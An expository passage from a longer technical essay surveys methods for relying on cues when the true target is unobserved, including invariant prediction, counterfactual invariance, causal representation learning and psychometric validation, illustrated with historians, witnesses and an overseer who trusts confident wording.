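A river forecaster who knows the province can use insurance claims well, even though their meaning differs between provinces. Errors arise when the forecaster applies one province's interpretation to another. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how a model can learn the correct interpretation in a new environment without any labels from it.

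Their method uses a stable cue to make a rough guess at each label, then measures how the unstable cue relates to the guesses and corrects for the guesses' known error rate. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the probabilities that the guess is right when the label is 0 and 1. Then:

P(label = 1 | colour) = [P(guess = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

In the test environment of the coloured digits, only 10% of red images have the label 1. The model isn't given this figure, but it can predict the label from shape, which is right 75% of the time. Among red images it will predict 1 in 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of cases. The formula then gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, the correct figure. The model can now treat green, rather than red, as evidence for label 1 and combine colour with shape. If a green image is shaped like a 7, its shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of label 1 and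 its colour gives 9 to 1, which combine to 27 to 1. In the experiment, this raised test accuracy to 88.1%, against about 70% for IRM.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. The stable cue must be informative, though it can be barely better than chance if there are plenty of unlabelled cases. Its stated probabilities must be accurate. The two cues must also be independent among cases with the same true label. If the shapes of red digits were harder to read, for instance, the correction could go wrong. On a set of medical images, all the methods they compared performed about equally well after proper tuning.

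This is a good reason not to ban unstable cues outright. It also seems to suit a target nobody observes, since it requires no labels from the new environment. But developers must still know how accurate the stable cue is, and they normally learn this from labels in other environments.

### When the overseer's mistakes are stable

When nobody observes the target, the labels are only proxies for it. Testing a cue across settings then shows whether its relation to the proxy label is stable. A cue that tracks the overseer's habits could pass this test, because those habits may be as stable as the target itself.

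Suppose that in every environment, half of all claims are true, and confident wording is equally common among true and false claims. The overseer accepts every true claim and every confidently worded false claim. The share of claims that are confidently worded is 20% in one environment and 60% in another.

| | 20% of claims confident | 60% of claims confident |
|---|---|---|
| Confident claims the overseer accepts | 100% | 100% |
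| Other claims the overseer accepts | 50% | 50% |
| All claims the overseer accepts | 60% | 80% |
| Confident claims that are true | 50% | 50% |
| Other claims that are true | 50% | 50% |

A developer who treats acceptance as the target and applies invariant causal prediction will select confident wording as a predictor. The method rejects the empty set because the overall acceptance rate differs between the environments, and it keeps the set containing wording because the acceptance rate for a given wording is the same across them. This is not a statistical error, since confident wording does cause acceptance. IRM also gives no penalty to a model that predicts acceptance with 100% probability for confident claims and 50% for others. But the wording has a likelihood ratio of 1 for truth, so it provides no evidence about whether a claim is true.

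The same test can reject a good cue. A source's past record may indicate truth in every setting, but more strongly in some than in others. Its relation to acceptance then varies, so the record fails the test while the wording passes.

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two fictional students observe that predicting human annotations is often a stable problem, because annotators follow the same process everywhere. The students welcome this as an explanation of why ordinary training works so well. This stability helps with labels such as "cow", because annotators can see the cow, but when they can't see the target, they may all make the same mistake.

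The two imaginary counties from the discussion of arrests show the same weakness. Neighbourhood was related to arrests in the same way in both counties, so it would pass a test of stability, even though it affected behaviour in only one.

### Environments that could expose the mistake

A new environment helps only if it changes something that the existing ones hold fixed.

One way to vary the setting is to change the overseer. If a second overseer ignores wording and accepts only true claims, the acceptance rate for confident claims drops from 100% to 50%, and wording fails the test. This works only if the overseers have different habits, so it helps little if nearly everyone trusts a confident speaker. A disagreement between overseers also doesn't show which of them is right.

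Developers can test more directly whether confident wording predicts truth by using claims that someone can check. On those claims it does not predict truth, so relying on it is clearly a mistake. To extend this finding to claims that nobody can check, developers must assume that wording relates to truth in the same way for both kinds of claim. This again assumes stability across settings, and no data on the uncheckable claims can test that assumption.

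Developers might instead look for an environment where a different share of claims is true. If only 20% are true, the overseer accepts 100% of confident claims and 20% of the others, so the relation is no longer stable. But the relation changes for good cues too, since the same report from a reliable witness supports a lower probability when the claim was less likely to begin with. So developers can't use failure on this test to tell a worthless cue from a good one.

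An experimenter can learn more by giving the overseer the same claims in confident and cautious versions and comparing the acceptance rates. Rewording a claim cannot change the events it describes, so any difference must come from the wording. The experimenter needs to know this, but doesn't need to know which claims are true.

Statistics alone can't show which cues will hold steady across settings, as Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an example from restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlations don't reveal this difference, so finding it requires knowledge of language and its causes.

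For the two accounts of the bridge, a model could use a witness's past record under the stability view if good records have indicated true reports equally well in other towns and periods. It could not use the order of the accounts if that order varies between archives. But when historians' verdicts serve as the labels, a confident tone will also pass if historians across settings are equally inclined to trust it.

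## The view that a cue must be linked to the target by the right causal route

On the causal view, a model may rely on a cue only if the right kind of causal connection links the cue to the target. Confident wording passed the tests of stability because it affected the overseer's verdicts in the same way everywhere, but the causal view still gives a reason to reject it, since the wording has no connection with the truth.

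### Five ways to get a correlation

A cue can come to correlate with a target, or with the label that stands in for it, in five ways. In the table below, the target is whether a witness's account of the bridge is accurate. The last two columns show which cues are allowed under a strict rule, which accepts only causes of the target, and a looser rule, which accepts any cue whose links to the target will be the same in the new setting.

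| Source of the correlation | Example of a cue | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue produces the target | The witness stood close to the bridge | Allowed | Allowed |
| The target produces the cue | A second onlooker independently tells the same story | Excluded | Allowed if onlookers there report equally well |
| A common cause produces both | Good eyesight made the witness right about other matters too | Excluded | Allowed if eyesight matters as much there |
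| Someone selected cases on both | The account is plainly written, and the archive kept only accounts that were accurate or elegant | Excluded | Allowed only for accounts that passed the same selection |
| The cue affects only the proxy label | The account sounds confident, which impresses historians | Excluded | Excluded |

The effect of selection is the least obvious. Suppose that half of the town's accounts were accurate, half were elegant, and style was unrelated to accuracy. The archivists threw away the inaccurate plain accounts, so every plain account in the archive is accurate, while only half of the elegant ones are. Plain style is therefore excellent evidence of accuracy, but only within the archive.

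The strict rule rests on the principle behind invariant causal prediction, that the mechanism producing the target keeps working the same way when other things change. Genetics allows a direct test, because experimenters can interfere with one gene and measure the others. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) used such data to predict one gene's activity from that of others. The input genes remained good predictors when experimenters had interfered with a cause of the target gene. When the interference was with a gene merely correlated with the target, a model restricted to an invariant set of genes made less severe errors than one trained on the pooled data.

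But the strict rule excludes most of the evidence people have about things they cannot observe. Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, and historians learn about past events from their effects. *Feature salience* (2026) also notes that a correlation due to a common cause can be highly stable if both causal links are natural phenomena, and gives the search for biomarkers as an example.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out the cost of each rule in a simplified model of skin cancer. The disease score Y is the sum of two causes and some random noise, and each of two symptoms equals Y plus noise of its own. All the noise has a variance of 1. In a new population, one symptom reads higher by an amount t, for example because of a difference in skin tone. The mean squared errors there are:

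- causes only: 1
- causes and the unaffected symptom: 1/2
- all four features: 1/3 + t²/9

The last figure arises because the best prediction from all four features averages three estimates of Y, one from the causes and one from each symptom. A shift of t in one symptom therefore moves the prediction by t/3. Using all four features is best if t is below about 1.2, and worse than using the causes alone if t is above about 2.4. The strict rule is never the best choice in this example, since the unaffected symptom always helps.

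To apply the looser rule, a developer must know which symptom the new population affects. Kostin and colleagues point out that the developer cannot learn this from any amount of data from the old population. They show how a few labelled cases from the new population can help to choose between candidate models, and prove that more cases are needed as the difference between the candidates' errors shrinks. If nobody observes the target, there are no labelled cases, and the developer must rely on knowledge of how the symptoms arise.

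### Counterfactual invariance

Instead of listing every acceptable cue, a developer can name one feature that should make no difference. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this requirement into a definition. Let X be the input, such as a text, and Z the unwanted feature. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, except in cases with zero probability:

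f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

One of their examples is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. If replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the predicted rating, the model is not invariant to genre.

The definition does not mention the target, so anyone who can produce both versions of an input can test it directly. This is easy for a name and hard for a genre, because nobody has the review that the same person would have written about a horror film. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive signatures, statistical patterns that any invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Which signature applies depends on the direction of causation:

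- If the target produces the input, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.
- If the input produces the target, and a common cause links Z to Y, f(X) must be independent of Z.

Here Y is the target. A reviewer's opinion of a film produces the text, so the first signature applies to star ratings. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, an invariant model will correctly predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average. Its predictions must be unrelated to genre only among films with the same true rating.

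The second signature applies to predicting how many readers will vote for a product review as helpful, because they vote after reading it. Suppose that people who review books are unusually cheerful and people who buy books vote generously. Cheerful reviews will then get more votes without earning them. A model that is invariant to sentiment uses only the parts of the text that sentiment does not affect, so its predictions must have the same distribution for cheerful and gloomy reviews. (If selection rather than a common cause links sentiment to votes, the first signature applies instead, under a further condition.)

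Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for departing from one signature or the other. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the altered forms correlated with the score. Switching these forms changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the correct penalty and in 2.8% at best with the wrong one. The wrong penalty also reduced accuracy. In a test on natural reviews, it made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than no penalty did. A developer therefore has to know the direction of causation before training.

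Even the correct signature is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it describes the distribution of predictions, while the definition concerns each individual input. Invariance can also require a model to ignore useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which helps readers, but a model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore any detail that enthusiasm produced. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a model can exclude information that would be useful in every setting they consider.

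### Checking invariance without the target

Events cause testimony, so the signature that applies to witnesses is that a model's predictions are independent of how confidently a claim is stated, given whether the claim is true. To check this, a developer must compare the model's predictions for confident claims with those for cautious ones, separately among true claims and false claims, which is impossible if nobody knows which claims are true.

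The obvious substitute for the unobserved target is the proxy label. The overseer in the earlier example accepts every true claim and every confidently worded false one. Half of all claims are true, and wording is unrelated to truth. Suppose a model judges each claim only by the report of an independent witness who is right 80% of the time. The model ignores wording, so its judgments are invariant to wording.

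| Share of claims the model judges true | Confident claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Among true claims | 80% | 80% |
| Among false claims | 20% | 20% |
| Among claims the overseer accepts | 50% | 80% |

The first two rows show the correct signature, but the developer can't observe them, and the last row, which is observable, gives the wrong answer. The overseer accepts all confident claims, half of which are false, so the witness supports fewer of them than the overseer accepts. This makes the model appear biased against confident claims, and a penalty based on this comparison would push it to believe them more often.

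A model that reproduced the overseer's verdicts exactly would pass the same check, because it would make the same prediction for all claims with the same verdict, however they were worded. When the check uses the proxy label in place of the target, it favours an evaluation simulator over a model that follows the evidence.

The other signature, that the model accepts confident claims and other claims at the same rate, requires no label. The model passes here, judging 50% of each group to be true, but only because wording is unrelated to truth. If 60% of confident claims and 40% of the others were true, the same model would accept 56% and 44% and fail, although it still ignores wording. Forcing the two rates to be equal would make its answers worse. Rewording the claims and comparing the answers avoids both problems, but works only for features that an experimenter can change in this way.

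### Informative words and words that matter

Eisenstein compares counterfactual invariance with a simpler test that treats any single word informative about the label as suspect. Here, the label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the correct answer.

A cue can be informative about the target even when changing the cue would not change the target, and the reverse is also possible. In the earlier example of restaurant reviews, "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged. The opposite happens if four phrases are equally common: "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". "Delicious" appears in one positive and one negative phrase, so it is uninformative on its own, yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

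A witness's past record is like "delicious" in this respect. It changes how much weight the witness's account deserves, even though on its own it is not evidence of whether the bridge had fallen. A developer who kept only cues that individually correlate with the target would discard it.

### Recovering hidden causes

These causal rules start from a list of variables, but a photograph contains only pixels and a text only words. In causal representation learning, developers try to recover the variables behind such data. They assume that hidden causes z₁, …, z_N exist, such as the positions of the objects in a scene and the direction of the light, and that a mixing function f turns them into an observation, x = f(z). They then train an encoder to reverse the mixing.

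Observations of a single kind are not enough to identify hidden causes. Suppose two independent hidden causes, each following the standard bell curve, are mixed to produce photographs. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables with the same properties. A mixing function that first reverses the rotation would produce exactly the same photographs from the new pair, so no number of photographs could show which pair was the original.

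Several views of the same scene can provide the missing information. If two cameras photograph a scene in different light, the objects have the same positions in both pictures, and an encoder that must give the same output for both can't use the light. Interventions can also provide this information. If an experimenter changes one hidden cause, the variables it does not influence keep the same distribution, and the encoder's output must also keep the same distribution.

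Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing results of this kind follow from one principle, which imposes two conditions on the encoder. Its chosen outputs must preserve the known invariance, and they must retain all the information in the invariant variables. Without the second condition, an encoder that always gave the same output would qualify. Their theorem guarantees block-identifiability, which means that the recovered block ẑ is related to the true block z_A by:

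ẑ = h(z_A)

where h is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. The recovered block therefore contains all the information about the true block and no information about anything else. But h is unknown and can mix the variables within the block. If the block consists of temperature and humidity, the encoder might return their sum and their difference.

The guarantee assumes that the mixing function is smooth and reversible. It also assumes that developers know in advance which observations share an invariance, and usually how many variables the shared block contains. The invariance must fail whenever the encoding includes a variable from outside the block. Variables that no invariance covers cannot in general be recovered, but they can be if they are independent of the block and the encoder loses no information.

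To confirm that the invariance need not be causal, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain in which z₁ affects z₂ and z₂ affects z₃. They gave z₂ a new distribution but let z₃ continue to depend on the old value of z₂, which makes no sense as an intervention. The method still recovered z₁ and z₃, with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87 (1 would be perfect), but not z₂, which scored 0.07. Recovery depended on which distributions stayed the same, regardless of whether the change made causal sense.

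A practical test used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Adding a penalty for unequal errors across experiments reduced the estimate's average relative bias from 100% to 20%. People had labelled some frames as grooming or not, so the target was observable in this test.

### Naming a recovered variable

Even a perfect recovery would not settle which variable a person meant. Suppose a developer treats two witnesses' accounts as two views of one flood. The accounts share the state of the bridge, but they may also share a rumour that both witnesses heard and the town's writing habits. The theorem would put all of these in the same block. If some further invariance isolated a single variable, h could still reverse its scale, so a high value might mean either that the bridge had fallen or that it was standing. Yao and colleagues also leave discrete variables,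 such as whether the bridge had fallen, out of their theory.

No theorem in their framework identifies what a recovered variable represents. When people can observe the target, they can work this out by comparing the variable with a few labelled cases. Without such cases, a developer might look for the variable that best matches historians' verdicts, but that variable could represent what historians tend to believe. The diamond in the vault presents the same difficulty. One variable might track the diamond and another the camera's picture, and the two would agree whenever nobody had tampered with the camera.

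### Whether causal cues predict better

If causal cues are more reliable, models that use them should do better in new settings. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. All the data were in tables with named features, so they could use existing research to sort the features into groups.

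In the diabetes task, for example, the clearly causal features included sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The "arguably causal" group added features such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps cause them. The researchers trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and tested each on data from a new domain, such as another state or demographic group.

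In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were the most accurate, within error bars, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain than the accuracy of models that used only causal features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features. Special methods such as invariant risk minimization never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

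The researchers trained another 468,000 models to check these results. They removed or added single features in case they had misclassified one, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. The only exceptions were in predicting whether students would answer questions correctly, where some models did better without the feature that recorded which skill a question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not support the causal view.

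The causal models did worse partly because they had so little information. For hospital mortality, there were 5 causal features, 1,445 arguably causal ones and 7,491 in total. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common answer. Later figures in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) and its conference slides suggest that most of the gap lies between the small causal sets and the arguably causal ones. The table shows Reddy and colleagues' reported accuracy in new domains for the same three groups of features.

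| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features classed as causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Either the classification was wrong or unobserved causes were interfering. In a simulation where the non-causal features reversed their relation to the target, the causal model performed best. The causal rule therefore protects against such reversals, but they were rare or absent in the real data.

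Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders, unobserved factors that affect both the features and the target and whose distribution differs between domains. If such a factor affected only the features, the same features would indicate the same probability of the target in every domain. When it affects both, that probability can differ between domains even if the features cause the target. In one of their simulations, the target rises with a feature within each domain but appears to fall when the domains are pooled. Extra features then help because they roughly measure the hidden factor, even if they are neither causes nor effects of the target.

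Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists rarely expect causes to work the same way everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Other studies are more favourable to causal methods. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) trained models to respect independences that a causal graph implies, and these models had higher accuracy in the worst domain than all the other methods it tested.

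*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses 3,450 artificial tasks with known causal graphs. This separates the value of knowing the causal structure from the difficulty of discovering it. The Markov boundary of a target consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, the remaining features add no information about the target. In the bridge case, the boundary would include a witness's account, which is an effect of what happened, and the witness's eyesight, which is another cause of the account.

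Restricting a model to the true boundary reduced its typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 12% to 24% for three kinds of neural network. The gain was only 4% for boosted trees and 2% for LASSO, both of which already select features as they learn. But when Wan and colleagues used standard algorithms to find the boundary from data, the resulting models rarely beat models that used all the features. The algorithms ran out of computing time on the large tables where the true boundary helped most. They also tended to leave out necessary features, which harms predictions more than including redundant ones. The graph was the same in training and testing, so the gains came from removing noise rather than from handling a change of setting better.

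All these tests scored models against observed labels. In Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, for example, the label is whether someone has been diagnosed, and people with health insurance are more likely to be diagnosed. A model that uses insurance as a cue can therefore score well even where it misjudges who is ill. The causal view can justify excluding a cue that affects the label but not the target, but only if one already knows how the label was produced.

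In the flood case, the looser causal view allows a model to use a witness's vantage point, past record and agreement with independent onlookers. It excludes a confident tone if the tone affects only what historians believe. The model may use the order of the accounts only if the archivist who filed these two put the better witness first, which it cannot tell from the accounts themselves.

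## The view that a cue must be validated as a measurement

The causal view requires knowing how a label relates to something nobody has observed. Psychologists have worked on this problem for about a century, because nobody can directly observe anxiety, intelligence or honesty. They hold that one may rely on a measure only after validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures the intended property and not a related one.

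The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome everyone accepts as the thing of interest. An employer can compare applicants' scores on a typing test with how well they type once hired. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered what to do when no criterion is good enough. Suppose a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the ratings as the standard. A third measure would need validating too, as would any measure used to validate it.

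### Validity without a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl's solution begins with the construct, an attribute that a theory assigns to people and that should show in their test performance. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, a system Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. The test has construct validity to the degree that it captures the construct.

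They illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that ambitious students sweat more. In further studies, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how much a painful shock disrupts thinking (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation.

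If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the other measure or in the theory, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Even when predictions succeed, Cronbach and Meehl say, researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. People must also agree on what the construct means. Someone who takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting others may conclude that a test doesn't measure it, while someone who also includes repressed hostility may conclude from the same evidence that it does.

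Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose they define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring this gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that calls for some creativity, the same calculation suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36%. The true share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative, because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

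The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed a stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes. A test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, a network of correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but validity depends on what causes the scores.

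### Agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) divides evidence of a measure's validity into two kinds. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of traits it is supposed to differ from.

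They explain the need for both by pointing out that every score mixes a trait with a method. A teacher's rating of a pupil's honesty depends partly on the pupil's honesty and partly on how that teacher rates people in general. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate substantially.
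2. This correlation should be higher than any between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods researchers use.

The first concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed them. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' honesty and courtesy, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with the test's honesty score. That score correlated slightly more, at 0.16, with the classmates' ratings of poise. One likely reason is the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone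 raises every rating.

A single method can also make a trait appear where none exists. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers correlated at 0.64 with their attitudes to their bosses, which seems to suggest a general attitude to authority. But when the same people described their bosses using a checklist, their answers correlated at −0.10 with what they had said about their bosses in the interviews.

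Campbell and Fiske compare convergent validity to a historian's confidence in an account that many independent sources agree on. They add that independence is a matter of degree. A questionnaire and an observation of behaviour are more independent of each other than two halves of one questionnaire, which are hardly independent. Agreement is weak evidence if the sources had no opportunity to differ, as with the copied report of the flood.

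### Estimating accuracy with no true labels

Under strong assumptions, agreement between sources can reveal exactly how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows any of the true answers. Suppose three historians judge whether each of several thousand old claims is true. Half the claims are true, and each historian is equally accurate on true and false claims. Their errors are independent, so their judgments are related only through the truth of the claims.

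Let a historian's strength s be twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing has a strength of 0 and perfect accuracy a strength of 1. If we code "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, s is the correlation between the historian's judgments and the truth. The correlation between two historians is then the product of their strengths:

r₁₂ = s₁s₂, r₁₃ = s₁s₃, r₂₃ = s₂s₃

These are three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives:

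s₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose the correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the first historian has a strength of 0.8. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.8 gives the other two historians strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. The three accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%.

The equations have a second solution in which all three strengths are negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions give the same correlations, so we must also assume that the historians do better than chance.

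Statisticians have relaxed the other assumptions. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates, along with the probable true answers, when doctors record different answers about the same patients. It does not require the answers to be balanced. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that even two diagnostic tests can be enough if two populations have different rates of the disease and each test has the same error rates in both. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns, which are the two disease rates and each test's error rates for sick and healthy people. Both methods still assume that errors are independent among cases with the same true answer.

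### When the sources share a belief

Now suppose all three historians learned about the period from the same textbook, which is right on 75% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones. The historians sometimes misremember it, independently of one another and of the truth, and match it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The correlations between the historians are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, because the calculation is the same with the textbook in place of the truth.

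The first historian is right either by following the textbook when it is right or by misremembering it when it is wrong, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

| Historian | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if all follow the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% |
| Second | 80% | 65% |
| Third | 70% | 60% |

The two situations produce the same judgments with the same frequencies, so no amount of data from these historians can distinguish them. The difference matters most when all three agree that a claim is true. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is true are 84 to 1 (9 × 4 × 7/3), a probability of 99%. If they all follow the textbook, the probability is only 74%.

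Adding more historians who learned from the same textbook would not reveal the problem, and adding a better source might not either. Suppose an archaeologist who has never read the textbook judges the claims from physical remains and is right 80% of the time, more often than any of the other three experts. The archaeologist agrees with the textbook on only 65% of claims, so the method would report 65% as the archaeologist's accuracy, the lowest of the four. The data from the four experts would still fit the method's assumptions perfectly.

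If a second archaeologist of the same kind were added, the method would predict a correlation of 0.09 between the two, but the actual correlation would be 0.36. This contradiction would finally show that the five experts do not all follow one thing with independent errors. It wouldn't show which group follows the truth, since the archaeologists might share a faulty method of dating remains. As with a recovered variable that nobody can name, the statistics show that the sources have something in common but not what it is.

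Albert and Dodd gave a similar warning about diagnostic tests in 2004. When no definitive test exists, estimates of accuracy can be badly wrong if researchers make the wrong assumption about how the tests' errors are related. With only a few tests, different assumptions can fit the data almost equally well.

### Whether validation is circular

Validating a measure by its agreement with other measures and with a theory looks circular, because those also need validating. The philosopher Hasok Chang answers this charge with the history of the thermometer in a 2004 book, which lecture notes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature* summarise. Early scientists could observe temperature only through unreliable sensations of hot and cold. They inferred it from the height of a column of liquid, which required a law connecting the two. To test that law, they needed to know the temperature, which required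 a thermometer they could trust.

The choice of liquid made a large difference. Suppose three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one reads 26°C.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer fluids by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was the closest, but he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this in 1808, and nobody could test the assumption without a trustworthy thermometer.

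In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault demanded only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, since a real property can have only one value in a given situation. He tested this by varying how the thermometers were made. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This agreement did not prove that air thermometers were right. Granados Mateo notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that one can always think of something else to vary. When Regnault replaced the air in one thermometer with a different gas, the readings differed by up to 3 degrees.

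Scientists used air thermometers anyway, and their work with them helped produce the theory of heat that Lord Kelvin used to define absolute temperature around 1850. By that definition, gas thermometers are only approximately right. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, call this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists start from a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to learn more, and then use what they learn to correct it. The NYU notes compare this to Chang seeing the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them.

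Cronbach and Meehl had used the same example in 1955. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sensations, and later trusted thermometers over their sensations. Likewise, psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By then, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment.

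Chang's reply defeats the claim that circular validation must be worthless, but it depends on errors eventually causing disagreements. Another episode shows how much this matters. In the late 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Scientists later abandoned his method for several others that agreed with one another but not with the clay. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judged that each of these rival standards was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was their agreement.

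The three historians also agree, so agreement alone cannot explain why scientists were right to trust the rival methods. Those methods relied on different physical processes, such as how long a hot object took to cool and how much ice it melted, so it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all been wrong by the same amount. The historians could all share an error without any coincidence, because they read the same book. Scientists could also heat the same material again and measure it with different instruments, but nobody can rerun a past event to see whether the witnesses would report it differently.

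The philosopher Eran Tal doubts that psychology can repeat the success of thermometry. Barwich and Chang quote his worry that the same approach cannot show whether questionnaires about well-being measure what they should. They offer the sense of smell as a counterexample. In one common test, people try to identify odours, so a low score could mean that they failed to detect an odour or couldn't name it. Another test, which requires no words, records whether people sniff less at a bad smell. Someone who reacts to an odour they could not identify must have detected it. The second test helps because its likely errors differ from those of the first.

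The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Anna Alexandrova's complaint that psychologists who measure happiness often avoid developing a theory of it and rely instead on respondents' own ideas of what happiness is. Validation then becomes a narrow technical exercise, since there is little theory for the results to contradict.

### Validating labels in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach argued in 2021 that many machine-learning systems are measuring instruments, whether or not their developers see them that way. A risk score, for example, measures a construct such as dangerousness through observable proxies, and a mismatch between the two can harm some groups more than others. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to capture "link uncertainty". This uncertainty is low for a model that detects melanoma, because dermatologists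 know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. It is high for a model that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces, even if the model is accurate on its test data. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what people can learn from a model more than its internal complexity does.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turned part of this concern into formal conditions. Let Y* again be the target and Y the proxy label, and let A be the group to which a person belongs. Their conditions for an unbiased label depend on which comes first:

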